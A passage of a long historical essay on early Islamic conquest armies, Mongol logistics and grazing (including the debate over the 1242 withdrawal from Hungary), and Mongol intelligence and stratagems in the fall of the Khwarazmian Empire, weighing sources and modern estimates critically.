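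The loyalties of Christian Arabs are hard to explain by any single identity. Some men of the Lakhm and Judham, tribes from the Syrian borderlands, fought for the Muslims at the Yarmuk, while others from the same tribes, often described as Christians, fought for Byzantium, as did the Ghassan, old Byzantine allies. Neither a shared language nor tribe decided which side a man took. John Bar Penkaye, a Christian writing in northern Mesopotamia in the late 680s, reported many Christians among the conquerors' raiding parties.

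Donner takes this as support for his idea that Christians could belong to the early movement without converting. Hoyland objects that no source names anyone in that position, and that the Quran firmly rejects the Trinity, which most Christians considered essential. Following Crone, he adds that people can cooperate with a regime without fully joining it. This seems right, since a Christian who rode with a Muslim raiding party may have wanted booty or had a quarrel with the other side. His presence shows that the armies didn't depend on a shared faith, but it is little evidence of what the leaders believed. A state that could hire or bargain with outsiders, as Donner's earlier book describes, could easily have accepted his help.

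The expansion continued for decades after the conquests had given soldiers more money than their fathers could have expected. Plunder or hunger alone doesn't explain this, since many who came only for plunder should have gone home, and those driven by hunger had little reason to keep fighting. When the leaders fought civil wars, most tribesmen waited or joined one side. According to Donner, very few rebelled in their own name. Faith may have helped keep them together, but the stipends explain it more directly, because they gave even lukewarm Muslims a reason to want the state to survive. Religion better explains the first campaigns, when Medina had little money to offer and needed rival tribes to accept one leader.

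The Arabian army quickly lost its place. The caliph Abd al-Malik, who ruled from 685 to 705, built a new army mainly from Syrian tribes and stationed Syrians at Wasit, between Kufa and Basra, to control the old garrisons. Ibn Khaldun expected wealth to destroy solidarity within a few generations, but soft living may have had little to do with the Arabian army's decline. Donner attributes it to a change of policy by rulers who had grown up outside Arabia and understood its tribes less well.

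### What the early documents can settle

The conquerors left few documents from the first sixty years after Muhammad's death. Most of those Hoyland lists are requisition notes for the army, tax demands, prayers and coin inscriptions. These are good evidence of a working administration. Coins sometimes confirm that a governor held office when the later histories say he did, and papyri from Egypt show governors judging disputes.

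The coins also make it hard to argue that later writers invented the religious side of the movement. Donner describes one struck in Kirman, Iran, in 672. It still has a Persian king on one side and a fire temple on the other, but with the Arabic words "In the name of God" added in the margin. The coins don't show exactly what religion this was. Early versions of the Muslim statement of faith mention one God but not Muhammad. Donner suspects that this wording was meant to be acceptable to Jews and Christians too, while a few scholars have even doubted that Muhammad existed. Two coins, which Lindstedt dates to 658–59 and 672–73, carry the name Muhammad, but nothing on them shows which Muhammad it refers to.

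Christian chroniclers provide earlier evidence than the Arabic histories. Thomas the Presbyter, writing in Syriac around 640, reported that "the nomads of Muhammad" beat a Byzantine force near Gaza in February 634. The Armenian bishop Sebeos, writing in the 660s, described governors consulting the caliph on important matters, so the later accounts of a central command had some basis in fact. But these authors were outsiders, often hostile, and their accounts are fragmentary. Even Hoyland's *In God's Path* has to take much of its chronology and narrative from the later Arabic histories, according to its review in Reviews in History.

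The details of the stipend ranks and of Umar's orders about the rebels also come from those histories, whose writers sometimes adjusted the past to provide legal precedents, especially about taxes. We can be fairly confident that the early caliphs ran an organized state with a religious message, but much less confident about why any particular man fought for it, because no soldier's letters or memoirs survive.

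## Horses, grazing and relay messengers: the speed of Mongol armies

Between 1211 and 1279, Mongol armies fought as far apart as the Danube and the South China Sea. Chinggis Khan's decimal units kept them together, but they also needed food on marches of several thousand kilometres. Armies from farming countries usually carried grain in carts or took it from villages on the way. The Mongols mostly brought animals that ate grass, so they could travel very far if there was enough grass ahead.

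### Spare horses and food on the hoof

Every Mongol soldier led several remounts (spare horses) on campaign so that he could change to a fresh one. *All the Khan's Horses* (Rossabi, 1994) gives three or four horses per man, while *Hülegü Moves West* (Smith, 2007) gives five. Marco Polo gave about eighteen, which is hard to believe.

Mongol soldiers needed several horses each because the horses were small. Smith estimates that the average Mongol pony weighed about 270 kg and could carry about 46 kg for long, much less than the weight of a man with his saddle and weapons. The Mongols therefore overloaded a pony for one day and then let it walk without a rider for several days.

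Small horses were also easy to feed. Smith's *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire* points out that they could live on steppe grass alone, whereas larger horses need extra fodder. In winter they dug through the snow to reach the grass. John of Plano Carpini had to leave his own horses at the edge of Mongol territory because they couldn't dig for grass and the Mongols kept no hay or straw, according to a passage quoted in Vörös's *Ló az Árpád-kori Magyarországon*, a study of horses in medieval Hungary.

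The men lived on meat, milk and whatever they could hunt. They often hunted by riding in a huge circle and driving the game inward, a manoeuvre they also used in battle. According to Marco Polo, they could ride for ten days without lighting a fire, drinking blood from their horses' veins. HistoryNet suggests that horses fattened on the approach to Hungary gave the soldiers enough milk to fight for a week or so without worrying about supplies. If Smith is right that the riding horses were always geldings, the milk must have come from mares in the accompanying herds.

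Herds slowed an army down, though. Nomads moving with all their sheep, goats and cattle cover only 3 to 5 km a day, according to Smith. A commander could keep his food supply with him and move slowly, or leave most of it behind and move fast for a while.

### How far an army went in a day

Smith's best example of a fast march is the army that set out against the Volga region in 1236. He estimates it covered about 3,000 miles (4,800 km) in six months, or nearly 17 miles (27 km) a day. No source gives the departure date, so he assumes it left in spring. He thinks this was about as fast as a Mongol army could travel for long. Its ponies walked for about four hours a day at 4 miles an hour, and needed another eight hours to graze and eight to sleep. More remounts would not have raised this limit, because they had to graze too.

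Small groups could go much faster for a few days. The Mongols broke through the Verecke Pass into Hungary on 12 March 1241. The historian Denis Sinor (1999) reports that their scouts had reached Pest, roughly 300 km away, by about the time King Béla IV received the news there on 15 March. The scouts must have ridden about 100 km a day. Nobody has shown that a whole army kept up such speeds for weeks, though popular accounts often treat them as normal. Library of War's *Mongol Warfare*, for example, credits Mongol armies with 60 to 100 km a day.

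Some Mongol armies were slow. Chinggis Khan's grandson Hülegü left Mongolia in autumn 1254 and reached Baghdad in January 1258. Smith reconstructs a route of nearly 5,000 miles, which gives an average of 4 miles (6 km) a day, or 5 to 6 miles when the army was moving. It stopped to collect local troops, to wait out blizzards and summer heat, and to attend banquets, one lasting nearly forty days. It also brought siege specialists, who probably travelled with their families in ox-wagons. Smith suspects that Hülegü took fewer remounts than usual to save grass.

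Hülegü's army did depend on stored food. His brother Möngke, the Great Khan, sent men ahead to reserve all the pasture on the route as far as the river Oxus, build bridges, and have flour and wine ready for every soldier.

### Separate columns

An army that marches on one road leaves no grass for the horses at the back. The Mongols preferred to send columns by different routes and bring them together to fight. In 1256 Hülegü divided his army in northern Iran, and after marching for more than two months, the columns reached the castle of Maymun Diz at almost the same time.

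Messengers can't easily find a moving column in enemy country, so Mongol commanders relied on a timetable. According to Sinor, each commander had to be at a given place on a given date but could decide for himself what to do until then. He thinks this is why Mongol forces sometimes abandoned a siege or left a region they had just beaten, which their enemies mistook for defeat.

In 1241 three Mongol columns that had crossed Poland by different routes met outside Breslau on 2 April. They beat the Duke of Silesia at Liegnitz on 9 April, and two days later the main army under Batu destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohi, on the river Sajó. Sinor believes that Batu had wanted the other columns to join him before he fought, and that the close timing of the two victories was therefore unplanned. Batu had moved slowly to give them time, but King Béla of Hungary marched out and forced him to fight before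 they arrived.

### The yam

Inside their own territory, the Mongols could communicate better through the yam, a network of relay stations that kept horses and food for messengers and envoys. According to the *Secret History*, Chinggis Khan's son Ögedei, who ruled from 1229 to 1241, complained that messengers rode from camp to camp demanding animals, which delayed the messengers and burdened the people. He ordered the units of a thousand to provide permanent stations with keepers, riding horses, sheep to eat, mares to milk, and oxen and carts. His brother Chaghadai in Central Asia and Batu further west agreed to build connecting stations. Ögedei later listed the yam among the four good things he had added to his father's work.

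A traveller needed authorization to use the relay system, often a tablet called a *paiza*, which entitled him to horses and food. Princes handed out these tablets too freely, and Möngke eventually forbade merchants to use the relay horses.

Marco Polo, who served Kublai in China, describes stations about 25 miles (40 km) apart on the main roads, some with as many as 400 horses. He claims that urgent messengers covered 200 to 250 miles (320 to 400 km) a day. A messenger swapped his tired horse for a fresh one at each station, so he never had to wait for a horse to graze. Polo may have exaggerated, but the American Pony Express of 1860–61 came close to his lower figure, carrying mail about 300 km a day by the same method with stations closer together.

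Most people who used the yam were much slower. John of Plano Carpini left Batu's camp on the Volga on 8 April 1246 and reached the Great Khan's camp in Mongolia on 22 July. He rode hard and changed horses several times a day, but averaged only about 40 km a day, measured in a straight line.

### A race over 2,000 kilometres

The table compares journeys of 2,000 km at these rates. The infantry rate is Smith's estimate for ox-wagons without relays of fresh oxen, which is less than 10 miles (16 km) a day.

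| Traveller | Distance per day | Days for 2,000 km | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent relay message | 320–400 km | about 5 to 6 | Marco Polo |
| Envoy on relay horses | about 40 km | about 50 | John of Plano Carpini's journey |
| Mongol column | 26 km | about 77 | Smith |
| Infantry with ox-carts | at most 16 km | at least 125 | Smith |

Suppose a city under Mongol rule rebels. The nearest Mongol column is 2,000 km away, and an infantry army that wants to help the rebels is 2,000 km away in the opposite direction. The infantry knows about the revolt in advance and sets out the day it begins. The news doesn't reach the Mongols until day 6, but they still arrive on day 83, six weeks before the infantry.

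Without the yam, the messenger would have only his own remounts. If they had to graze every day like the army's other horses, he would need 77 days to deliver the news. The column would then arrive on day 154, about a month too late. In this example the faster march saves 48 days and the faster message saves 71.

The advantage shrank outside Mongol territory, where there were no relay stations. An invading commander's reports travelled quickly only after they reached the first station.

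### How long a pasture lasts

Sinor assumes that a horse needs about 25 acres (10 hectares) of grazing for a year, though he warns that such estimates vary widely. An army of 50,000 riders with four horses each has 200,000 horses, which would need 5 million acres, or about 20,000 square kilometres, for a year. They would graze about 55 square kilometres a day, so a pasture of 1,000 square kilometres would last them about 18 days.

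An army that keeps moving can easily find enough grass. At 26 km a day, it needs a strip of fresh grass only about 2 km wide. The strip would have to be wider in early spring, when the grass has barely started to grow, or if other animals have already grazed there. But if the same army camps in one place for a month, its horses eat the grass from more than 1,600 square kilometres and have to walk further from camp every day.

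Sieges were therefore a problem. During Hülegü's siege of Maymun Diz, some of his generals complained that the horses were thin and that fodder would have to come from as far away as Armenia. Earlier that year the army had rested for a month at Ustuva in northeastern Iran and left when the grass was gone.

### Why the Mongols left Hungary

After Mohi the Mongols occupied Hungary east of the Danube. They crossed the frozen river early in 1242 and ravaged the west, but by May they had left the country. No Mongol source explains why. John of Plano Carpini thought they left because Ögedei had died in December 1241, and historians repeated this for a long time. Sinor once believed it too, but later objected that Batu never returned to Mongolia for the succession and stayed on the steppe of southern Russia.

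Sinor thinks the Mongols ran short of grass in Hungary. He puts the country's grazing land at 42,000 square kilometres, enough for 415,136 horses. At five horses per man, that would support 83,027 riders, fewer than the roughly 100,000 he thinks were there. But a few lines earlier he assumes four horses per man, which would raise the number to nearly 104,000. The shortage therefore depends on assuming five horses per man, or on counting the other animals that were certainly eating the same grass.

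The area is doubtful as well. *Climate of doubt* (Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues, 2017) gives the Hungarian Plain as 110,000 square kilometres. Not all of it was pasture, but if it had been, it would have fed more than a million horses at Sinor's own rate. The paper also cites a count from the 1770s of 13,500 cattle, 1,100 horses and 18,000 sheep on a single pasture of 200 square kilometres near Debrecen. Leaving out the sheep, that is about seven times as many animals per square kilometre as Sinor allows. A count from five centuries later can't establish the capacity in 1242, but it makes Sinor's figure look low.

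Ulf Büntgen and Nicola Di Cosmo proposed that the Mongols left Hungary because of wet ground, not a fixed limit on grass. In *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242* (2016), they used tree rings to show that four warm summers, the last in 1241, were followed by a cold 1242 that was unusually wet in some areas. They argue that melting snow and rain turned the plain into marsh, which reduced the pasture, slowed the cavalry and made fortresses harder to attack. The Mongols had apparently meant to stay, since they had spared crops and set up a basic administration in 1241.

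Pinke and colleagues reject almost every step of this argument. They say spring floods usually improve the grass on a plain prone to drought. Batu later based himself near the marshy Volga delta, so marshes evidently didn't deter him. Büntgen and Di Cosmo cite Székesfehérvár in Hungary and Trogir in Croatia as places that mud had protected, but Székesfehérvár always stood among marshes and Trogir is an island. Pinke and colleagues attribute the famine that followed to the invasion, which had stopped farmers from sowing and harvesting. They also quote a letter in which Béla told the pope that the Mongols could settle in Hungary "marvellously well" with their animals.

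In their *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'* (2017), Büntgen and Di Cosmo answer that Béla wrote this political letter in 1250 and wasn't describing the spring of 1242. He was asking for help, so he had a reason to make a new invasion sound likely. They also object to using modern harvest figures, because engineers have since drained much of the country, and argue that mud can stop cavalry even when it is good for grass.

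That last point is fair, but their evidence for mud is thin. The tree rings mainly record summer conditions, and the Mongols had gone by May. A summer drought index reflects some moisture left over from spring, but not enough for us to infer what the ground was like in March. Their maps also show the exceptional wetness of 1242 in northwestern Hungary and the countries beyond it, not in the eastern plain where the Mongols had spent most of the occupation.

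The one good piece of medieval evidence that grass mattered is a chronicle from Split, quoted by Vörös. It reports that the Mongol prince hunting Béla along the Adriatic brought only part of his army there in March 1242, because there wasn't enough grass for all his horses. This shows that grazing limited one force on a rocky coast at the end of winter, but not that a lack of grass forced the whole army to leave Hungary.

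Other explanations for Batu's withdrawal from Hungary don't involve pasture. Pinke and colleagues stress that Hungarian troops held the Danube for about ten months, and *Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls* (Pow, 2012) points to fortifications. Historians also disagree about what Batu wanted. *Changing Objectives of Batu's Campaign in Hungary* (Yurasov, 2026) lists destruction, reconnaissance and a base for further conquest among the proposed aims. If he came only to raid and to punish Béla for sheltering the Cumans, a steppe people who had fled from the Mongols, his departure needs no further explanation. Lack of pasture may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

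### Wet years in Mongolia

Trees in dry country grow wider rings in wet years, so old wood can show how wet a given year was. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, built a 1,112-year record this way. They found that the years from 1211 to 1225 were persistently wet to a degree unmatched in the last thousand years. They say the wet years "likely" produced more grass, and therefore more horses for the conquests. To test the link between rings and grass, they compared recent tree rings with satellite images of Mongolia's vegetation from 1980 to 2010, according to Inside Science.

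The wet years can't have brought Temüjin to power, because he had united the steppe by 1206, before they began. When he attacked the Jin in 1211, there had been no time to breed larger herds, though good grass could have helped him to keep campaigning. Pederson and colleagues suggest that an earlier drought helped him to rise by worsening the disorder among the tribes. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* dates this drought to 1180–1190.

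Nobody has a count of Mongol horses for these years, so the idea that more grass meant more cavalry is an inference. Di Cosmo, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that researchers would still have to prove that a larger state needs land of a certain productivity.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, found the opposite weather further west. Their tree-ring data show that the years from 1230 to 1238 were among the driest in more than a thousand years on the plains of eastern Europe. They argue that drought weakened the farming states there and hardened the ground for cavalry. Failed harvests could well have weakened the Russian principalities. The argument about hard ground is less convincing, because the Mongols attacked the Russian towns in winter, when frost hardens the ground anyway. Drought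 would also have left less grass for the Mongols' horses.

According to these studies, rain helped the Mongols in Mongolia, drought helped them in Russia, and rain drove them out of Hungary. All three claims could be true, since the places and seasons differ. But if both wet and dry years can explain a victory, unusual weather during a successful campaign is weak evidence that the weather caused the success.

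## Mongol intelligence and the collapse of the Khwarazmian Empire

A Mongol army with enough grass and spare horses could reach distant enemies, but its commander still needed to know which roads had water, which towns would fight and which enemy officers hated each other. Chinggis Khan learned much of this from people who lived or traded on both sides of the frontier. This knowledge greatly helped him destroy the Khwarazmian Empire, which covered most of Iran and Central Asia, between 1219 and 1221.

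### Merchants, envoys and captives

The Mongols made little cloth, so foreign merchants could sell it to them at a good profit. According to Juvayni, Chinggis Khan posted guards on the roads who gave merchants safe conduct and sent those with the best goods to him. This let him question people who had recently been in the markets of Bukhara or Samarkand.

Some Muslim traders who joined Genghis Khan early went on to serve the Mongols as officials and envoys. Ali Khoja, who came from near Bukhara, later governed the town of Jand for them. Because Hasan Hajji had relatives in Suqnaq, on the river Syr Darya, the Mongols sent him to urge the town to surrender, but the townspeople killed him.

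In 1218 Chinggis Khan sent the Khwarazmian ruler, Shah Muhammad II, three envoys, all Muslims from the shah's own lands. Al-Nasawi, who later worked as secretary to the shah's son, says that the shah summoned one of them, Mahmud, at night, gave him a jewel and asked him to spy on the Mongols. When the shah grew angry at the Mongols' pretensions, Mahmud assured him that their army was tiny compared with his. Al-Nasawi can hardly have known exactly what the two men said in private. But Barthold thought this was Mahmud Yalavach, who later governed the shah's former lands for the Mongols.

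Envoys also reported on what they saw. At Jand, whose garrison had fled, an envoy named Chin Temür calmed a hostile crowd by promising to keep the Mongol army away. He then told his commander that the townspeople were weak and couldn't agree on anything. The Mongols had not planned to attack Jand, but now they did, and they took it almost without a fight.

Scouts rode far ahead of the columns, and officers questioned important captives before killing or releasing them. Unplanned battles could also provide intelligence. Some time before the invasion, the shah met a Mongol force that was hunting fugitives on the steppe under Chinggis Khan's eldest son, Jochi. The Mongols said they had no quarrel with him, but he attacked anyway. They fought him until dark, withdrew in the night and told Chinggis Khan how large the shah's army was and how well it fought.

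The shah also gathered intelligence, through an embassy he sent to the Mongols in China around 1215 and through merchants his officials used as spies. The Mongols' advantage came mostly from how they used information, especially about their enemies' quarrels.

### Two offers that divided an enemy

Küchlüg, a Naiman prince who had escaped from Chinggis Khan, seized the throne of Qara Khitai in 1211. Many of his subjects were Muslims. He banned their public prayers and crucified an imam in Khotan who had argued with him about religion. In 1218 the Mongol general Jebe invaded with perhaps 20,000 men and announced that everyone could keep their own faith. According to Juvayni, the people of Kashgar then killed the soldiers Küchlüg had billeted in their houses.

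Küchlüg fled into the mountains and rode into a valley with no way out. The ground was too rough for the Mongols, so they told some local hunters that they would ask nothing more of them if they caught him. The hunters handed him over.

Jebe gave up nothing by offering freedom of worship, because the Mongols had no religion that they wanted others to adopt. Juvayni had reasons to tell the story this way, since he was a Muslim in Mongol service and wanted to show that God punished those who persecuted Islam. Even so, it's hard to explain how Küchlüg lost his kingdom so quickly unless many of his subjects refused to fight for him.

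The second offer, to discuss peace, was a trick to find a route over the Caucasus. The Mongol generals Jebe and Subutai had chased the shah across Iran in 1220. After his death they continued west, took money from Tabriz and beat the Georgians. According to Ibn al-Athir, a historian in Mosul writing at the time, they then asked the ruler of Shirvan to send envoys for peace talks. He sent ten. The Mongols killed one and threatened to kill the rest unless they showed them a road across the mountains.

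North of the mountains, the Alans, a settled people of the Caucasus, had joined forces with the Qipchaqs, Turkic nomads whom Europeans called Cumans. The first battle was indecisive. The Mongols then offered the Qipchaqs gold and clothing to leave, telling them that Mongols and Qipchaqs were one people and that the Alans were foreigners with a different religion. The Qipchaqs accepted. The Mongols defeated the Alans, then caught the Qipchaqs while they were scattered and took back more than they had given.

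The trick depended on the Qipchaqs not knowing the Mongols, and it failed the next time. Qipchaq survivors fled to the Russian princes and warned them. When Mongol envoys told the princes that their quarrel was only with the Qipchaqs, the princes killed the envoys. Jebe and Subutai instead drew the Russians and Qipchaqs into a long pursuit, then destroyed their army at the river Kalka in 1223. The Volga Bulgars ambushed the Mongols on their way home and killed many of them. Subutai returned to the region in 1236 as the leading general of a much larger invasion.

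### The shah and his mother

The Khwarazmian Empire looked strong in 1218, but most of its territory was newly conquered. Muhammad's family came from Khwarazm, the country around the lower Oxus, and his father had conquered much of Iran only in the 1190s. Muhammad himself took Transoxiana, the rich land between the Oxus and the Syr Darya, between about 1210 and 1212. He removed its local rulers and crushed a revolt in Samarkand with a massacre. He then quarrelled with the caliph in Baghdad, whose blessing would have helped him, and marched on the city, but a blizzard stopped him. Juvayni remarked that Muhammad had acted as Chinggis Khan's advance guard by destroying so many neighbouring princes.

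Muhammad's mother, Terken Khatun, was the daughter of a steppe chief. Fleet and Temple, in *Indian Antiquary Vol 13*, trace her to the Bayaut, a section of the Yemek people, and say that several of her relatives came to Khwarazm with their tribes and joined Muhammad's service. Historians usually call these soldiers Qipchaqs or Qanqli, two closely related peoples. They were the shah's best troops, and many were more loyal to her than to him.

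Terken Khatun, the mother of Shah Muhammad II, effectively ruled the old capital, Gurganj, while he held court in Samarkand. She often overruled his decrees. According to al-Nasawi, officials who received conflicting orders from the two obeyed whichever had the later date. She also kept the shah's most capable son, Jalal al-Din, from becoming heir because she preferred a half-brother whose mother came from her own people.

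### The caravan at Otrar

In 1218 Chinggis Khan told each of his sons and commanders to give two or three of their men gold or silver and send them to trade in the shah's lands. Juvayni says the resulting caravan was made up of 450 Muslims. It stopped at Otrar, a frontier town on the Syr Darya. The governor, Inalchuq, a relative of Terken Khatun, accused the merchants of spying, killed them and kept their goods.

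The sources disagree about who was to blame. Al-Nasawi says that the shah only gave permission to detain the merchants and that Inalchuq killed them out of greed. Juvayni also describes Inalchuq as greedy, and as offended that an Indian merchant had addressed him too familiarly, but says that the shah approved the killings. A governor would have taken a huge risk by killing another ruler's merchants without at least a hint of approval from the shah. The accusation of spying was probably partly true, since merchants on both sides carried information, but it hardly justified killing 450 people, most of whom had presumably come to trade.

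Chinggis Khan sent three envoys to demand that Shah Muhammad hand over Inalchuq. Muhammad killed one and humiliated the other two. His refusal was less reckless than it looks, because Inalchuq was a kinsman of the shah's best officers and a foreign ruler would have executed him. Al-Nasawi thought the shah could not have given him up even if he had wanted to.

Historians still argue over whether Chinggis Khan had meant to invade anyway. He was at war with the Jin, and most of what he had done until then suggests that he wanted trade. His family and commanders lost their own money and men in the killings. Chinggis left Muqali in China with a small army and took most of his troops west.

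### How large the armies were

Rashid al-Din, a Persian historian who served the Mongols around 1300, wrote that Chinggis Khan had more than 600,000 men and the shah 400,000. Juzjani put the Mongol army at 800,000. Both Mongol figures are impossible, since there were only about a million Mongols of all ages.

Modern estimates of the invading army's size range from 75,000 to 200,000. Barthold, a Russian historian whose study of Turkestan first appeared in 1900, put it at 150,000 to 200,000, but thought that no more than 70,000 of these were Mongols. The rest came from subject peoples such as the Uighurs. Frank McLynn estimates about 120,000 men and Smith 130,000, while Carl Sverdrup puts it as low as 75,000. McLynn suggests that the shah had 200,000 soldiers, while Sverdrup estimates about 40,000, not counting some town militias.

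| Estimate | Mongol army | Shah's army | Mongols for each Khwarazmian | If the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid al-Din | over 600,000 | 400,000 | at least 1.5 | Neither side could have fed its army for long |
| Sverdrup | 75,000 | 40,000 | 1.9 | The shah would have been badly outnumbered in open battle, so staying behind walls made sense |
| McLynn | 120,000 | 200,000 | 0.6 | The shah gave up a large advantage by splitting his army |

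Sverdrup estimated the size of the shah's army by assuming that the chroniclers exaggerated both armies by the same factor. They probably exaggerated the Mongol army more, because Muslim writers explaining a Muslim defeat had more reason to inflate the enemy's numbers than their own. The shah may well have had more than 40,000 men. Some historians treat it as certain that the Mongols outnumbered him, but by McLynn's figures the shah had the larger army.

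The figures for single cities are no more reliable. Juvayni puts 60,000 men in Otrar and 110,000 in Samarkand, together more than four times Sverdrup's total for the whole empire. Modern estimates for Otrar range from 5,000 to 15,000.

### Separate garrisons and forged letters

The shah's advisers could not agree on a plan. One wanted to gather the whole army on the Syr Darya and attack the Mongols while they were tired from the march. Others preferred to let them into Transoxiana, where the defenders knew the ground, or to retreat south towards Ghazna and India. Muhammad distributed his troops among the main cities and then left Transoxiana himself. He seems to have expected the Mongols to plunder the countryside, fail to take the cities and go home.

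Al-Nasawi reports that a Mongol trick led to this decision. Badr al-Din al-Amid, a Khwarazmian official from Otrar, hated the shah for killing several of his relatives and went over to Chinggis Khan. He told the khan about the quarrel between the shah and his mother, Terken Khatun, and suggested exploiting it. Badr al-Din then forged letters in which Terken Khatun's officers offered to help the Mongols because the shah had treated her badly. A Mongol agent posing as a deserter brought the letters to the shah, who believed them and split up his army.

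The story is plausible, since it resembles what the Mongols did to the Qipchaqs and Alans. But al-Nasawi wrote about twenty years later, in the service of the shah's family, and blaming a clever forgery was kinder to the shah than blaming his fear. Badr al-Din also appears to have changed sides only after the Mongols reached Otrar, and the shah must have placed most of his garrisons before then. If the forged letters existed, they probably made him trust his officers even less, but they don't explain his original plan.

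### From Otrar to Samarkand

The Mongols reached Otrar in the autumn of 1219. Chinggis Khan left his sons Chaghadai and Ögedei to besiege it and waited nearby with a larger force, apparently hoping that the shah would come to relieve the city. When he didn't, Chinggis Khan divided his army again. Jochi went down the Syr Darya towards Jand, and 5,000 men went upstream to Fanakat and Khujand.

Otrar held out for five months, according to Juvayni. Then Qaracha, a general whom the shah had sent to help Inalchuq, left by night with most of his troops, and the Mongols entered through the gate he had used. They captured him, questioned him closely and executed him, saying that a man who had betrayed his own master would not be loyal to them either. They did not apply this principle consistently, since they had employed Badr al-Din. Inalchuq defended the citadel for another month because he knew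 that the Mongols would kill him even if he surrendered.

Meanwhile Chinggis Khan and his youngest son, Tolui, had gone around the main defences with perhaps 50,000 men, crossing about 300 miles of the Kyzyl Kum desert. The small town of Zarnuq surrendered, and a local Turcoman guided them from there along a little-used road. Juvayni travelled it some thirty years later, when people called it the Khan's Road. At Nur, the advance guard cut down trees at night and made ladders. They then rode slowly up to the town holding the ladders in front of their horses, and the watchman took them for a caravan.

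Chinggis Khan appeared outside Bukhara in February or March 1220, far behind the shah's front line. Samarkand now had Mongols to its west as well as its north and east. Most of Bukhara's garrison tried to break out, and the Mongols destroyed that force near the Oxus. The townspeople opened the gates, though some soldiers fought on in the citadel.

Samarkand was the shah's strongest city, and many people thought it would take years to capture. Chinggis Khan spent a day or two riding around its walls to study them before allowing an attack. The garrison fought in the open, then sent out its war elephants, which panicked under the Mongol arrows and trampled their own infantry. The religious leaders went out to negotiate and opened a gate. The city fell about a week after the siege began, probably in March.

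The garrison's Turkish soldiers may have expected the Mongols to accept them as fellow nomads. The Mongols encouraged this by shaving the front of the soldiers' heads in the Mongol style, then killed them the same night.

### The pursuit of the shah

At Samarkand, Chinggis Khan learned that the shah had crossed the Oxus with only a few men. He sent Jebe and Subutai with up to 30,000 riders to catch the shah before more troops could join him.

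The shah had reason to fear his own officers. Juvayni says that some relatives of the shah's mother plotted to kill him during the retreat. Someone warned him, so he slept elsewhere, and in the morning his tent was full of arrow holes. He fled through Nishapur into western Iran, where one of his sons had an army waiting, but he didn't stay to lead it. He reached an island in the Caspian Sea and died there in the winter of 1220–21, after naming Jalal al-Din as his heir.

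According to al-Nasawi, Chinggis Khan had also sent Terken Khatun a message saying that he was at war only with her ungrateful son and would leave her lands alone. She didn't accept, but she left Gurganj and took refuge in a mountain fortress in northern Iran. The Mongols besieged it until the water ran out, and she spent the rest of her life as a captive in Mongolia.

### Gurganj, Parwan and the Indus

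Jalal al-Din went to Gurganj to claim the throne, but the Qipchaq officers there preferred his half-brother and planned to murder Jalal al-Din, who escaped with a few hundred horsemen. The city then chose as its ruler Khumar Tegin, a relative of Terken Khatun whom Juvayni mocked as a king for a day.

A small party of Mongols came up to the gates of Gurganj and began driving off cattle, and many of the defenders chased them into an ambush. Gurganj still resisted longer than any other large Khwarazmian city. The Mongols had to make projectiles out of mulberry wood because there were no stones nearby. Rashid al-Din says that Jochi and Chaghadai quarrelled until their father put Ögedei in charge. The defenders wiped out 3,000 Mongols who tried to seize a bridge inside the city. Even after Khumar Tegin surrendered, the inhabitants fought on street by street until the spring of 1221.

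While Tolui destroyed the great cities of Khurasan in eastern Iran, Jalal al-Din gathered an army at Ghazna, in today's Afghanistan. Two commanders, Amin Malik and Sayf al-Din Ighraq, supplied most of his men. Chinggis Khan sent his adopted brother Shigi Qutuqu against Jalal al-Din with about 30,000 troops. The two armies met at Parwan, north of Kabul, in 1221.

Jalal al-Din told his horsemen to fight on foot, holding their horses' reins. On the second day Shigi Qutuqu put felt dummies on the spare horses to make it look as if reinforcements had arrived. Some of Jalal al-Din's officers wanted to retreat, but he refused. His men wore down the Mongol charges with arrows, then mounted and drove the Mongols from the field in the worst Mongol defeat of the war.

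The victors then quarrelled over the plunder. Amin Malik struck Ighraq with a whip in an argument about a horse, Jalal al-Din didn't dare to punish him, and Ighraq left with a large part of the army. Chinggis Khan was already approaching, so fast that his men had no time to cook. He reached Ghazna two weeks after Jalal al-Din had left and caught him on the bank of the Indus, in November 1221 according to al-Nasawi.

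The Mongols surrounded Jalal al-Din's remaining troops on three sides, with the river on the fourth. Chinggis Khan wanted him alive, so the Mongols held back their arrows. Jalal al-Din charged them repeatedly, then took a fresh horse, jumped with it into the river and got across. Chinggis Khan stopped his men from following and told his sons that a father should have a son like that. He later sent a force into India, but it failed to catch Jalal al-Din and gave up its siege of Multan because of the heat.

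### Was splitting the army a mistake?

In military terms, the shah's plan was poor. A garrison usually holds out in the hope that a relief army will come, and he left none in Transoxiana. The Mongols could therefore attack the cities in any order they chose. If he had divided 40,000 men equally among ten cities, a Mongol column of 50,000 would have outnumbered each garrison by more than twelve to one. If he had divided 200,000, the odds would still have been 2.5 to 1. He also put his Turkish horsemen behind walls, where they lost the mobility that made them valuable.

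The plan was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. Steppe armies had often failed to take walled cities, and Otrar and Gurganj held out for months. The shah may not have known how many siege engineers the Mongols had brought from China. If he had marched to relieve Otrar, he would have met the army that Chinggis Khan was holding back to fight a relief force.

The best argument in the shah's favour is that he had reason to distrust his officers. A general at the head of a united army could have deposed him, and the plots against him and Jalal al-Din show that some officers were willing to try. But these plots came after the defeats had begun, when officers had less to gain from loyalty. The same army had fought hard for him against Jochi not long before. The battle of Parwan supports both sides of the argument, since troops from different peoples beat the Mongols there under a good commander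 but broke up soon afterwards.

Garrisoning the cities seems a defensible choice for a ruler in Muhammad's position, especially if Sverdrup's numbers are nearer the truth. His flight is harder to defend. He could have given Jalal al-Din, who had asked for a command, a smaller force of trusted men to hold the Oxus or harass the besiegers. After the shah fled, each governor had to decide alone whether to fight for him.

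### Mongol skill or Khwarazmian weakness

The Mongols took 23 years to conquer the Jin, a state about a century old that kept fighting after it lost its capital. The Khwarazmian Empire fell to many of the same commanders in about two years, which suggests that the empire's weakness explains much of the speed. The comparison is rough, however, because after 1217 the Mongols fought the Jin with only a small part of their army.

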